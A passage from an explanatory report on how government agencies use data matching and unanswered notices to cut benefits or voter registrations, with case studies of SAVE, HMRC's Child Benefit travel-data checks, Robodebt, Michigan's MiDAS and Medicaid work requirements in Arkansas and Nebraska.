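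Some states acted on those answers before checking them. Missouri told local officials to bar flagged voters from voting while it verified the results. When it sent out revised lists in January 2026, the number of flagged voters in St. Louis County fell from 691 to 133. Texas sent its counties a list of 2,724 potential noncitizens and told them to remove people who did not respond to a demand for proof of citizenship. In July 2026, the state told counties to reinstate any removed voters who had already shown that proof to its public safety department (Contreras, 2026, *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens*).

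Officials found more errors as they checked further. In December 2025, Travis County in Texas learned that 11 of its 97 flagged voters had given that department proof of citizenship. By May 2026, the county put the number at 65 (The Washington Times, 2026). By September, Texas had confirmed nearly 600 flagged voters as citizens and referred 117 people for investigation (Contreras, 2026).

The latest figures come from a December 2026 study by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. SAVE flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked, and 22% of those flagged were citizens (Stella, 2026, *1 in 5 'potential noncitizens' flagged by DHS database are citizens*). The think tank said the true share was "likely higher". At these rates, checking a million voters would produce 180 flags, about 40 of them on citizens. Citizens make up a large share of the flags because so few noncitizens are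 registered. The study concluded that SAVE is useful as a first screen but performs poorly when used alone to determine citizenship (Nissenbaum, 2026, *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*).

In defense of the tool, USCIS told Congress that its staff reached the right answer in 98% of manual checks in 2025, down from 99% the year before. That figure does not measure the share of flags that were wrong. Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division responsible for SAVE, told ProPublica and The Texas Tribune that if the tool cannot verify citizenship, the state has to decide whether to keep the voter on its rolls. This correctly treats a flag as "unknown". But Broderick has also said that the agency refers flagged voters to DHS for possible criminal investigation.

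Utah used SAVE as one step in a longer check. *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (2026) reports that driving licence records left the citizenship of 71,314 voters unclear, and SAVE reduced that number to 8,836. Staff then reviewed the remaining records and reduced the number to 486. The state wrote to all 486 voters and received 52 replies. It could confirm only one noncitizen on its rolls, who had not voted.

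## Matching records that have gaps

States that check their voter rolls with SAVE are doing data matching, as the agency was when it compared Denning's claim with the directory of new hires. An agency starts with a fact that affects entitlement, such as where a claimant lives, and finds another body whose records should show it. The agency sends that body a file of names, dates of birth and official numbers, and a program pairs each person with the records that seem to belong to them. The program then compares one item in the paired records, such as an address or a sum of money, and flags differences above a set size. Staff may check the flagged cases against other information the agency holds before they write to the people who remain and decide what to do.

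When an agency matches records, the other source often has no entry for an item, or has it only in a form that does not match. The agency can then take the missing entry to mean that something did not happen, as the UK tax authority did when airline data showed a parent leaving the country but not coming back. It can also fill the gap with an estimate, as the Australian government did when it knew roughly what people had earned in a year but needed fortnightly figures.

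### Missing return flights

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. With some exceptions, a family qualifies only while it lives in the UK, but after the first claim HMRC may not hear from a parent again until the child turns 16. If the family emigrates without telling HMRC, the payments can go on for years. HMRC estimated total Child Benefit overpayments in 2024-25 at £270 million, or 2% of spending on the benefit, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. Unreported moves abroad are one of the main causes.

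In 2021 HMRC began discussing the use of travel data with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The data come mainly from Advance Passenger Information, the details that airlines and other carriers must submit before a journey, so the data record only an intention to travel. Someone who cancels at the last minute or misses the flight still appears to have left. The UK does not collect border control data on people leaving the country, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems do not hold its records of people entering. HMRC therefore had no border records to check the airline data against.

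A record of a family's return journey could be missing for several reasons. In 2024 and 2025 HMRC used only flight data, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry appeared to have stayed there. The same happened to families from Northern Ireland who flew out of Belfast, landed in Dublin on the way back and drove home across the land border. There was almost no chance of detecting these families' returns, so the missing records were no evidence that they had emigrated. Some travel records also belonged to other people.

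### The 2024 pilot

The Digital Economy Act, which allowed the two departments to share data, required them to run a pilot first. HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office identified 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks, and HMRC dropped 79 of them for reasons such as a death or an enquiry already under way.

Experienced staff then looked up the other 4,183 in the records of Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax. A continuing UK job during or after the supposed absence suggested that a claimant was still in the country, so HMRC closed the case and kept paying. This check removed 527 people, or 12% of the original matches. HMRC used it only to close cases. A missing payroll entry did not suggest that a parent had left, because PAYE does not cover self-employed people. Parents without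 an entry stayed in the group under investigation.

HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claimants, immediately suspended their payments and asked for proof that they lived in the UK. It found 2,245 of them ineligible, which was 61% of the enquiries and 54% of the matches it had investigated. Its other Child Benefit enquiries found fraud or error about half the time. HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in incorrect payments and that the full programme would save £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the minimum of £3 that the government normally expects.

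The other 46% of the matches were wrong, although the travel data wrongly flagged only about 1% of the eligible families in the sample (1,938 out of nearly 198,000). As with SAVE's flags, true cases were also rare, with the 2,245 ineligible claimants making up only about 1% of the sample.

### The 2025 rollout

When HMRC began the national rollout in August 2025, it made three changes to the process. One was to move the payroll check from the start of an enquiry to the end. The check takes judgement because a payroll entry may be a company pension or come from an international employer. The experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were not yet available, and HMRC thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. Operations, analysis and policy staff made this decision at a workshop in May 2025, without a formal assessment of the risk to claimants.

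HMRC also wrote a longer letter for anyone whose flight had gone to a country in the European Economic Area. It had 73 questions, compared with 14 in the pilot, ran to 14 pages, and asked for evidence such as payslips and letters from a doctor and a school. HMRC had not tested it. HMRC cannot say how many claimants received this version but believes most did.

The third change, which nobody planned, was that the Home Office searched for absences over the previous five years instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. HMRC did not notice until the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants with a match was about the same as before. The longer window made it more likely that an absence dated from before the claimant's child was born and so had no bearing on the claim.

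New enquiries rose from about 200 in the first week to more than 5,000 in the week of 20 October. By the end of that month, HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment in every one. It told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because a staff member made each suspension. But without the payroll check, that person had much less evidence to weigh against the match.

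The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*, a report by the Belfast news site that first exposed the problem, describes some of the families. One woman lost her benefit over a trip to Norway that she never made because the wedding she was going to was called off. Another lost hers after missing a flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis. Tina Pearson, a single mother in Yorkshire, was told that she had moved to Spain, though she had no passport and had never been there. She thought HMRC's letter was a scam and ignored it until the money stopped.

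The pilot had given little warning about Northern Ireland. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told MPs that it had probably included only 140 cases there (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*). The rollout included 826, and HMRC eventually found that 744 of those families, or 90%, were eligible. A random sample of 200,000 people is large enough to estimate an overall error rate, but it can easily miss a fault that affects only one region or route.

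HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October. It restored a simpler form of the payroll check and, as a result, automatically reinstated 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply and let them confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK. The BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* reported that the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee called the decision to drop the earlier checks a "costly error".

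### Why the counts differ

The National Audit Office found that 59% of the 23,794 claimants were either confirmed as eligible or removed by the payroll check. Press reports had put the share of legitimate claimants at 63%. That figure came from *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament that gave the position at the end of November 2025.

HMRC later withdrew the numbers behind it. The department explained in a March 2026 letter that it had wrongly included cases that staff had assessed but never opened (summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise*, 2026). HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), published a corrected series that September.

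| Position at | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of November 2025, as first reported | 14,994 (63%) | 1,019 (4%) | 7,781 |
| End of November 2025, corrected | 10,800 (45%) | 1,000 (4%) | 12,000 |
| April 2026, National Audit Office | 14,156 (59%) | 9,010 (38%) | 628 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 (61%) | 9,300 (39%) | 100 |

The 63% was therefore too high at the time, and it came close to the final result only because HMRC later cleared several thousand more families. The 4% was more misleading. An MP quoted by The Detail took it to mean that only 4.3% of the families had claimed incorrectly, when about half of the cases were still open. Eligible families had a reason to send in their evidence quickly, so HMRC closed most of their cases by mid-November. It closed most of the ineligible cases in January and February. The count of ineligible families is also less certain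 than the word "confirmed" suggests, because HMRC ended payments to people who never replied.

The fall in confirmed ineligibility, from 54% of matches in the pilot to 38% in the rollout, is harder to explain. Moving the payroll check cannot explain it, because both percentages include the people the check removed. HMRC attributes the fall to the telephone confirmations, and the National Audit Office agrees that these probably lowered the standard of proof. If so, some of the people HMRC cleared may have been living abroad. The five-year window may also have contributed, by bringing in old absences unrelated to the current claim. The published figures do not separate the two effects.

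If HMRC had run the check first, fewer families would have lost money in the meantime. It would have opened 18,467 enquiries instead of 23,794, and about 49% of them would have ended in a finding of ineligibility. It would also have avoided 5,327 suspensions, more than a third of the suspensions of families it later cleared. These figures slightly overstate the benefit, because the simpler check tended to favour claimants and may have cleared a few people who had emigrated.

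### Savings and the March 2026 redesign

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than half the £128 million it had expected from the first year. Before the rollout, it had forecast savings of £366 million over five years. Marks now expects the programme to save less than that, but HMRC has not yet published a new figure. By April 2026, HMRC had taken more than 22,500 calls and paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation. The total is small mostly because few people complained. HMRC has no figures for how long families waited for their money.

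HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, and staff now check payroll records before they contact anyone. They also exclude people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and cases where the child was born after the absence. The travel data now include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. Claimants have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payment, and another month before it makes a final decision. The first letter asks for two kinds of evidence, bank statements and travel bookings. It used to ask for at least four.

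HMRC opened only 50 new cases a week at first. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 and closed about 650. It found almost half of the closed cases ineligible, close to the 49% that an early payroll check would have produced in the first rollout. The final share could be higher if ineligible cases again take longer to close.

The redesign has not removed every gap. A self-employed parent who cancels a flight can still receive a letter, because neither the payroll data nor the travel data will show that she stayed at home. But she now has a month to explain, and HMRC continues to pay her during that time. To recover some of the lost savings, Marks proposes to resume looking further back for absences, but to exclude those that ended before the claim began.

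### Robodebt and income averaging

In Australia the other source did have a record, but it had too little detail. From July 2015 to November 2019 the Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, Robodebt, to recover benefit overpayments. The scheme went back as far as the financial year 2010-11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the financial regulator APRA.

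People on benefits had reported their income each fortnight, and the department had paid them on that basis. The tax office held income figures from employers, but these were totals for longer periods. To compare the two, the scheme used income averaging, which meant spreading the tax office's total evenly over the fortnights in the period and treating the result as the person's income in each one. Filling a blank with an average is a standard statistical technique that prediction models often use, but the scheme used the average as the basis of a debt.

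Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a year and nothing for the other 13. Averaging her yearly income of A$26,000 gives A$1,000 a fortnight, which adds up to the correct total but is wrong for every fortnight.

For example, suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned. Someone who earns A$2,000 in a fortnight gets nothing, someone who earns A$1,000 gets A$100, and someone with no earnings gets the full A$600. The three people below each earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and declared no earnings in the fortnights for which they claimed.

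| Claimant | Claimed benefit in | Received | Real overpayment | Overpayment by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei | The second half, after losing her job | A$7,800 | A$0 | A$6,500 |
| Tom | The first half, while working | A$7,800 | A$7,800 | A$6,500 |
| Priya | The whole year | A$15,600 | A$7,800 | A$13,000 |

Mei told the truth and was entitled to everything she received, while Tom hid all his earnings. Averaging gives them the same debt, so the calculated debt is no evidence about which of them was honest. Priya does owe money, but averaging makes her debt two-thirds too large.

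Averaging gives the right answer only if a person earns about the same every fortnight, and people who move on and off benefits often do not. An expert who wrote a report for the later public inquiry argued in The Conversation that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings over a tax year, because the tax year does not match the academic year. The Federal Court of Australia's summary of its first ruling on the class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), concluded that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was an unreliable basis for a debt.

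### Who had to prove the earnings

An unreliable estimate would have done less harm if the department had used it only to choose whom to ask. Instead, according to Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, when averaging suggested an overpayment, the department determined that the recipient owed the money unless they supplied enough information to explain the discrepancy. It could then collect by reducing their later benefits, taking their tax refunds or drawing on their bank accounts.

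This reversed the burden of proof. A body that claims a debt normally has to prove that it exists, but the department had no record of what a recipient had earned in any given fortnight. Under Robodebt the recipient had to fill that gap, sometimes with payslips several years old. Mei would have had to prove that she earned nothing in the second half of the year, which is harder than proving that she earned something. If she could not, or never saw the letter, the department's estimate became a finding. Under the US Department of Labor's 2017 guidance, by contrast, Denning's quarterly wage total could not by itself prove an overpayment for a particular week.

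The government eventually admitted that debts based only on averaging had no proper legal basis. The scheme had continued even though an administrative tribunal had rejected the method in many individual cases and the government had received legal advice that it was unlawful. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

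The court's 2021 declarations made a debt invalid if the government had relied solely on averaged tax data and had no other evidence that the person's earnings were likely to have been constant. They did not ban averaging outright. A payslip from each end of the year showing the same wage might have supplied such evidence. Some of the 433,000 people, like Priya or Tom, presumably had been paid incorrectly, but the government had not proved it.

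### Refunds and settlements

The government agreed to withdraw the averaged debts and refund the A$751 million. It also agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, to settle the class action. The court approved the settlement in June 2021. At the time, it saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to explain the scheme as a "stuff-up".

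The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry set up in August 2022 under the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. Holmes called it a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface to the commission's July 2023 report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The inquiry uncovered new evidence about what officials had known. Members of the class action used this evidence to challenge the 2021 settlement and to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, the deliberate or reckless misuse of official power.

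The parties agreed on a second settlement in September 2025. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) put it at A$548.5 million, made up of A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million to administer the payments and A$13.5 million in legal costs. Beach approved it in June 2026 and set aside the orders approving the first one, though people could keep what they had already received. He also extended the new settlement to people who suffered a psychiatric illness after the death of someone pursued under the scheme, because many documented deaths were connected with the debts. SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered. The New Daily (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the withdrawn debts and the two settlements.

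### The case for matching

Both programmes found real overpayments. HMRC had no other reliable way to identify families who had emigrated without telling it. The alternative, asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility periodically, would have burdened millions of people to find a small minority. HMRC told The Detail that matching let it contact fewer than 2% of claimants. Even the badly run first rollout identified about 9,300 people whom HMRC judged ineligible, some of whom might otherwise have been paid until their children turned 16.

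Robodebt's notices also led to debts that rested on better evidence. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the original class action had no averaged debt. For this group, the department used the tax data only as a reason to inquire, and calculated what they owed from payslips, bank statements and other information they had supplied. The court thought their claims would probably fail because the income figures were accurate, even if an unlawful notice had prompted people to provide them.

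A yearly total can sometimes prove more than that. If Priya drew benefit all year and declared no earnings, and an employer correctly reported paying her A$26,000, she must have left something out. But the total does not determine how much she owes. Under the invented rule, the overpayment could be as little as A$600, if she earned all the money in a single fortnight, or as much as A$13,000, if she earned it evenly over the year, as averaging assumes. The department would have needed her payslips to know the real figure, and until it had them it could properly have claimed no more than A$600.

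Athow made a similar point to MPs, saying the travel data should be "only the start of an enquiry". The payroll check shows how useful a second source can be at that stage, because a cancelled flight or a drive home from Dublin affects the airline data but not an employer's payroll records.

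## Unanswered notices and unreturned forms

HMRC could clear a family by checking payroll records, without contacting them. When an agency has no such records, it has to write to the person, and if no answer arrives, it usually decides against them. But a reply depends on several steps, and the claimant controls only some of them.

### The links behind a reply

A file shows no reply to a notice if any one of seven steps fails. The agency has to send the notice, and the post or a website has to deliver it. The claimant has to open it, understand it, and have the documents or knowledge to answer it. The answer then has to arrive before the deadline, and the agency has to record it on the right file.

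Let p1 be the chance that the first link holds, p2 the chance that the second holds if the first has, and so on. Then

P(reply recorded) = p1 × p2 × p3 × p4 × p5 × p6 × p7

If every step worked 95% of the time, the agency would record a reply from only about 70% of people. The table uses invented figures to show what happens to 1,000 people who are all entitled to their benefit.

| Link | How it can fail | Chance it holds | People left |
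|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | The program skips a case with an incomplete address | 99% | 990 |
| Delivered | The letter goes to an old flat | 93% | 921 |
| Opened | The claimant takes it for an advertisement | 95% | 875 |
| Understood | The claimant doesn't realise that it needs a reply | 95% | 831 |
| Answerable | A former employer won't supply the payslips | 95% | 789 |
| Answered in time | The claimant puts it off, or is in hospital | 92% | 726 |
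| Recorded | A clerk scans the answer into the wrong file | 97% | 704 |

No link loses more than 8% of the people who reach it, but 296 of the 1,000 end up on file as not having replied. That is close to the 30% assumed for eligible claimants in Denning's case. At most 109 of the 296 chose not to reply, by leaving the letter unopened or putting off the answer. The agency caused 32 of the failures, including 22 where the person had answered on time.

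The agency usually sees only the two ends of this chain, the date it issued the notice and the lack of a reply. Each of the seven links would have to hold about 99.2% of the time for silence to meet the one-in-19 limit calculated earlier.

Averages also hide large differences between people. For someone who moves often, works shifts and reads little English, each link might hold only 80% of the time, and the chance of a recorded reply would then be 21%.

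### Court summonses in New York

Two field experiments in New York City show how much some of these links matter. Police there issue summonses for offences such as drinking in public or disorderly conduct that require the recipient to appear in court 60 to 90 days later. About 40% of recipients, or 100,000 people, missed their court date in 2015. When someone misses the date, the court issues an arrest warrant, and the absence is itself an offence that can bring a $250 fine and up to 15 days in jail.

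When the research began, the summons form was the only notice people got. It gave the court date at the bottom, below the defendant's height, weight and hair colour, and mentioned the warrant only on the back. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, tested a new form with the date and place of the hearing at the top and the warning about the warrant in bold on the front.

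The city introduced the form gradually between March and August 2016. Each police officer carried one pad of forms and switched to the new design when the old pad ran out or a supervisor handed out new ones. This let the researchers compare people who received an officer's last old forms with people who received the same officer's first new ones. The two groups had similar offences and court histories. The new form reduced missed court dates from 47% to 40.8%, a relative fall of 13%.

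The second experiment covered 23,243 people who had received the new form and given the officer a mobile number. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either no texts or three in the week before the hearing. Of those who received no texts, 37.9% missed their hearing, compared with 29.9% of those who received them. Texts that warned of the warrant reduced missed hearings by 8.9 percentage points. Texts that only gave the hearing details and suggested making a plan, such as setting an alarm, reduced them by 6 points, and a mixture of the two reduced them by 9.9 points.

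The 6-point reduction is the better evidence of simple forgetting, because a suggestion to set an alarm is unlikely to change the mind of someone who had decided to skip court, while a warning about arrest might. If so, about one in six of the missed dates in this group happened because people forgot or had not planned. The true share of unintended absences is probably higher, since a text cannot help someone who has no childcare that day. But only about 11% of defendants gave a phone number, and those who did were slightly more likely to attend even without texts.

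Fishbane and colleagues estimate that the form and the texts avoided at least 30,000 warrants over three years. They also found that members of the public thought missing court was more deliberate than missing a medical appointment, and that this made them favour punishment more and reminders less. Prosecutors, judges and other professionals were more likely than the public to think that defendants missed court unintentionally. A legislator or software designer who has never worked in a court may well share the public's view.

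Reminders also make the remaining silence more informative. Suppose a text reminder cuts the share of claimants who don't reply from 30% to 15% among the eligible, but only from 60% to 50% among the ineligible. Ineligible claimants were twice as likely as eligible ones to stay silent, and are now 3.3 times as likely, so the likelihood ratio of silence rises from 2 to 3.3.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

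Michigan's unemployment agency did the opposite: it attached a severe consequence to a notice that many people were unlikely to see. The agency had reasons to look for overpayments. Unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* adds that the state's auditor found the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. In 2013 the agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to check eligibility and detect fraud.

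A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a case brought by people the agency had accused. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. Like Robodebt, it sometimes created a discrepancy itself by averaging a person's quarterly earnings. It then sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for an answer. Many recipients had found work months or years earlier and no longer used the account. If the claimant did not answer in time, MiDAS automatically recorded fraud, and it could do the same if it classed the answer as unsatisfactory.

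The claimant then had to repay the benefit and pay a penalty of up to four times that amount, plus interest. An alleged overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 before interest. The agency collected by taking wages and tax refunds. According to Carr, some people lost their homes or went bankrupt, and some were still failing credit checks years later.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the automated fraud findings and concluded that 20,965 (93%) were wrong. Robert Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, gives figures from the fuller review. Of the 40,195 findings made by the software alone, 85% were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had taken some part.

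Carr puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. Charette's percentages imply about 34,000 wrong findings by the software alone and about 44,000 in all. The lower error rate when staff took part suggests that human review helped, but the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and an error rate of 44% is still very poor. All these percentages concern fraud, and some of the people the agency cleared may still have owed money, because an agency can overpay an honest claimant.

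A fault in importing data also contributed to the errors, so some claimants had to explain a discrepancy that existed only in the agency's computer. Few could have done so even if they had opened the questionnaire. When lawyers challenged the findings, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence to support them.

In *Cahoo*, the court refused to dismiss the claim that officials had violated the right to notice and a hearing before the state takes a person's property. For that ruling, it assumed the allegations were true and did not decide whether the officials were liable.

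The other main case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, took about nine years. The state argued that the time limit for suing ran from the date of the agency's notices, so the claimants had sued too late. In 2019 Michigan's Supreme Court held that it ran from the seizure of their money, which they could hardly have missed. In 2022 the court allowed them to seek damages under the state constitution. A lower court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024 for about 3,000 people, an average of less than $7,000 each. The state had already repaid benefits and other money to many of those accused.

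### Why silence cannot show intent

As in Denning's case, a fraud finding depends on what the claimant knew when they made a statement. A missing reply can be evidence of that knowledge only if people who lied are more likely to stay silent than people who made an honest mistake.

Sending the questionnaire to a disused account removes almost all of that difference. Suppose 90% of both honest and dishonest claimants never open it. Of those who do open it, 30% of the honest claimants and 60% of the dishonest ones fail to answer. Overall, 93% of honest claimants and 96% of dishonest ones are silent, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.03. An agency that put the chance of fraud at 10% beforehand should raise it to 10.3%.

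Better delivery would solve only part of the problem. A person who misunderstood how to report a part-week of work may be just as frightened by a letter about fraud as a person who lied, and just as inclined to ignore it. Silence might then help the agency identify people who were overpaid, but it would not show whether they had lied or made a mistake. To determine that, the agency needs evidence from the time of the claim, such as the wording of the question or whether the claimant had reported similar work correctly before.

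### Renewing Medicaid without a form

Medicaid is the US public health insurance program for people on low incomes. States run it under federal rules and must periodically check that everyone enrolled still qualifies. Medicaid does not treat an unreturned form as fraud, but a state can still end someone's coverage because a form or reply did not arrive, without finding the person ineligible. This is called procedural termination.

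A state first tries to confirm that a person still qualifies by using records it already has, such as wage data and files from other benefit programs. If these show that the person qualifies, the state renews coverage without asking the person for anything, which officials call an "ex parte" renewal. If the records are missing or inconclusive, the state has to request the information, and the person's coverage then depends on all seven links.

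The largest test of this system came after the Covid-19 pandemic. From March 2020 the federal government paid states extra to keep people enrolled in Medicaid, and states resumed removals in April 2023. A tracker run by KFF, a US health policy research group, counted more than 25 million removals by September 2024, 69% of them for procedural reasons such as an unreturned form. Some of these people had presumably found other insurance and saw no reason to return the form. Before the checks resumed, federal analysts had predicted that 15 million people would lose coverage, including 6.8 million who still qualified.

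States should never have sent some of the unreturned forms. In 2023 federal officials found that about 30 states had been running the automatic check on whole households instead of individuals. If the state could not confirm a mother's income, it sent the family a form. If the family did not return it, her children could lose coverage even though records already showed that they qualified under the higher income limit for children. The states had to restore coverage to nearly 500,000 people, many of them children.

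### Arkansas in 2018

Work requirements make eligibility depend on how people spend their time, which a state often cannot confirm from its records. In June 2018 Arkansas began requiring some Medicaid recipients to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. They had to report their hours every month unless the state's data showed that they complied or were exempt. At first they could report only through a website that closed from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. each night. Recipients who had no satisfactory report for three months in a calendar year lost coverage for the rest of that year.

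More than 18,000 people, nearly a quarter of those subject to Arkansas's Medicaid work requirement, had lost coverage by the time a federal judge stopped it in March 2019. In *Medicaid Work Requirements* (2019), Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three comparison states. They estimated that more than 95% of the people targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. About a third of those subject to the requirement had heard nothing about it. The share of Arkansans aged 30 to 49 without insurance rose from 10.5% to 14.5%, and employment did not significantly increase.

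As in the example of the 10,000 letters, these figures limit how much the missing reports could prove. If fewer than 5% of people failed the requirement and about 25% lost coverage, at most one in five of those who lost it had failed the requirement. The 95% is uncertain because the survey relied on what people said about their own work, but the share failing the requirement would have to be more than twice as high for most of those who lost coverage to have lost it correctly.

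### Nebraska since May 2026

A 2025 federal budget law imposed a similar requirement from January 2027 in most states that had expanded Medicaid to more low-income adults. Nebraska began on May 1, 2026, and the rule applies to about 70,000 people there. They need 80 hours a month of work, study, volunteering or a work program, or an income of at least $580 a month, according to Nebraska Public Media's *As Medicaid work requirements go into effect Friday*. The $580 equals 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage. Parents of children under 14 and people with serious health conditions are among those exempt.

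An existing member has to show only one qualifying month since the last renewal, but most applicants must qualify in the month before they apply. Someone who lost a job in March and applied in May could therefore fail a test that an existing member with the same history would pass.

Nebraska's health department checks its own data first and contacts the person only if the data are not enough (Nebraska DHHS, 2026). The person then has 30 days from receiving the request to reply. The department also texts people who have opted in. Counting from receipt gives people more time than counting from mailing, but an agency that uses ordinary post can only guess when a letter arrived.

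The state's Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, said that income and healthcare data can automatically confirm that 74% of people comply or are exempt, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Nebraska begins Medicaid purge as work rules kick in*. If that rate applied to 1,000 people who all satisfied the rule, 260 would have to reply. If the links held as often as in the table above, 77 of them would lose coverage. From 2027 the state will check twice a year instead of once, which gives each link twice as many chances to fail.

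Nebraska's first data on why people were denied or lost Medicaid under its work requirement cover the period through August. Nebraska Appleseed, an advocacy group that opposes the requirement, reports in *MEDICAID Expansion Work Requirements* that the state refused 557 applications and dropped 533 members. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families breaks these figures down in *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026).

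| Group | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Members who lost coverage | 533 | 92% had not provided requested information |
| Applicants refused under the work rule | 557 | 84% for procedural reasons |
| Other applicants not enrolled | 4,434 | "Any other reason" |
| Members renewed for qualifying activities | 2,449 | 97% met the income threshold |

About 490 existing members therefore lost coverage because the state did not get the information it requested. Nobody has published how many of them were working or exempt. Among the people who kept coverage, 61% were exempt, mostly as parents or because of poor health. If the other 39% are the 2,449 people in the last row, roughly 6,300 people kept their coverage and about 8% of those checked lost it. The similarity to the 77 in 1,000 in the invented example is a coincidence, because the real 8% includes an unknown number of people who did not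 meet the rule.

The 4,434 applicants in the third row are a larger source of uncertainty. "Any other reason" could cover high incomes, withdrawn applications or missing documents. If half of these people had failed to answer a request for information about the rule, the total of 1,090 refusals and losses would triple. The state could settle the question by reporting each reason separately.

In the last row, only about 70 of the 2,449 people qualified through something other than income, such as study or volunteering. This may be because few people qualify in those ways, or because people who do were more likely to lose coverage. Wage data cannot show volunteering, for example, so volunteers are more likely to need to reply.

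A legally blind mother in Lincoln, whom Nebraska Appleseed calls Jane, spent more than an hour on the phone to learn that the rule did not apply to her. The first two officials she spoke to thought it probably did. She could not have learned this from her letters, because her category of Medicaid does not appear on any notice or on the state's website. While she was still unsure, she considered having a medically necessary port removed before her coverage ended.

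*Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (Pradhan, 2026) reports that shortly after Eli McCreary of Omaha was diagnosed with kidney cancer, he learned from a hospital that he had lost his coverage. The hospital had cancelled his appointments. His insurer told him he had a "work issue", although he said he was disabled. The insurer eventually resolved the problem because he had turned 65, the age at which the work rule no longer applies. Nebraska Appleseed says his treatment was delayed by more than two months.

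The losses so far are much smaller than an estimate, reported by CBS News, that about 25,000 Nebraskans could lose insurance under the new rules. Even if all 533 losses came from a single month's renewals, a year at that rate would produce about 6,400. The estimate may have been too high, but Nebraska has also applied the rule more gently than it could have by letting people declare their compliance without documents. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026) warned that Nebraska's early results would for this reason be a poor guide to other states.

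### The case for deadlines and self-reporting

Nebraska's officials defend the requirement as a way to help people towards work. Governor Jim Pillen called it "a hand up, not a handout", and Gonshorowski told Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026) that it was a chance to "reach out a hand" to members. Supporters also expect federal savings of $325 billion over ten years. Opponents say that earlier requirements, such as Arkansas's, did not increase employment. The savings figure is not evidence that the rule identifies the right people, because a state saves as much by dropping an eligible person as by dropping an ineligible one.

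A stronger argument for asking people to report is that no database records how many hours someone volunteered at a food bank or cared for a disabled relative. If a state relied only on its own data, it could recognise little except paid work and diagnosed illness. Self-reporting lets other people qualify, and if the state accepts a signed declaration, they don't need to find payslips or letters. That repairs the "answerable" link, but it means the state will accept some false declarations.

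Many states seem willing to accept that drawback. Of 43 states surveyed, 29 planned to accept declarations, nine were considering it and five did not want to, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families. The center objected to a federal policy requiring states to verify the declarations and considered that policy unlawful.

The general case for acting on silence applies to Medicaid too. Many states pay private insurers a fixed monthly amount for each member, so without a deadline for responding, a state would keep paying for someone who had moved to another state, even if that person never saw a doctor.

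These arguments justify closing a case after a reasonable time, but not treating the closure as a finding that the person was not working. The distinction matters if the person comes back. Federal Medicaid rules have generally allowed people who lose coverage over an unreturned renewal form to send it in within 90 days without a new application. This limits the harm of a wrong decision for someone healthy, but it does much less for a patient like McCreary, which is a reason to phone people who are in the middle of treatment before ending their coverage.

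### The option to delay

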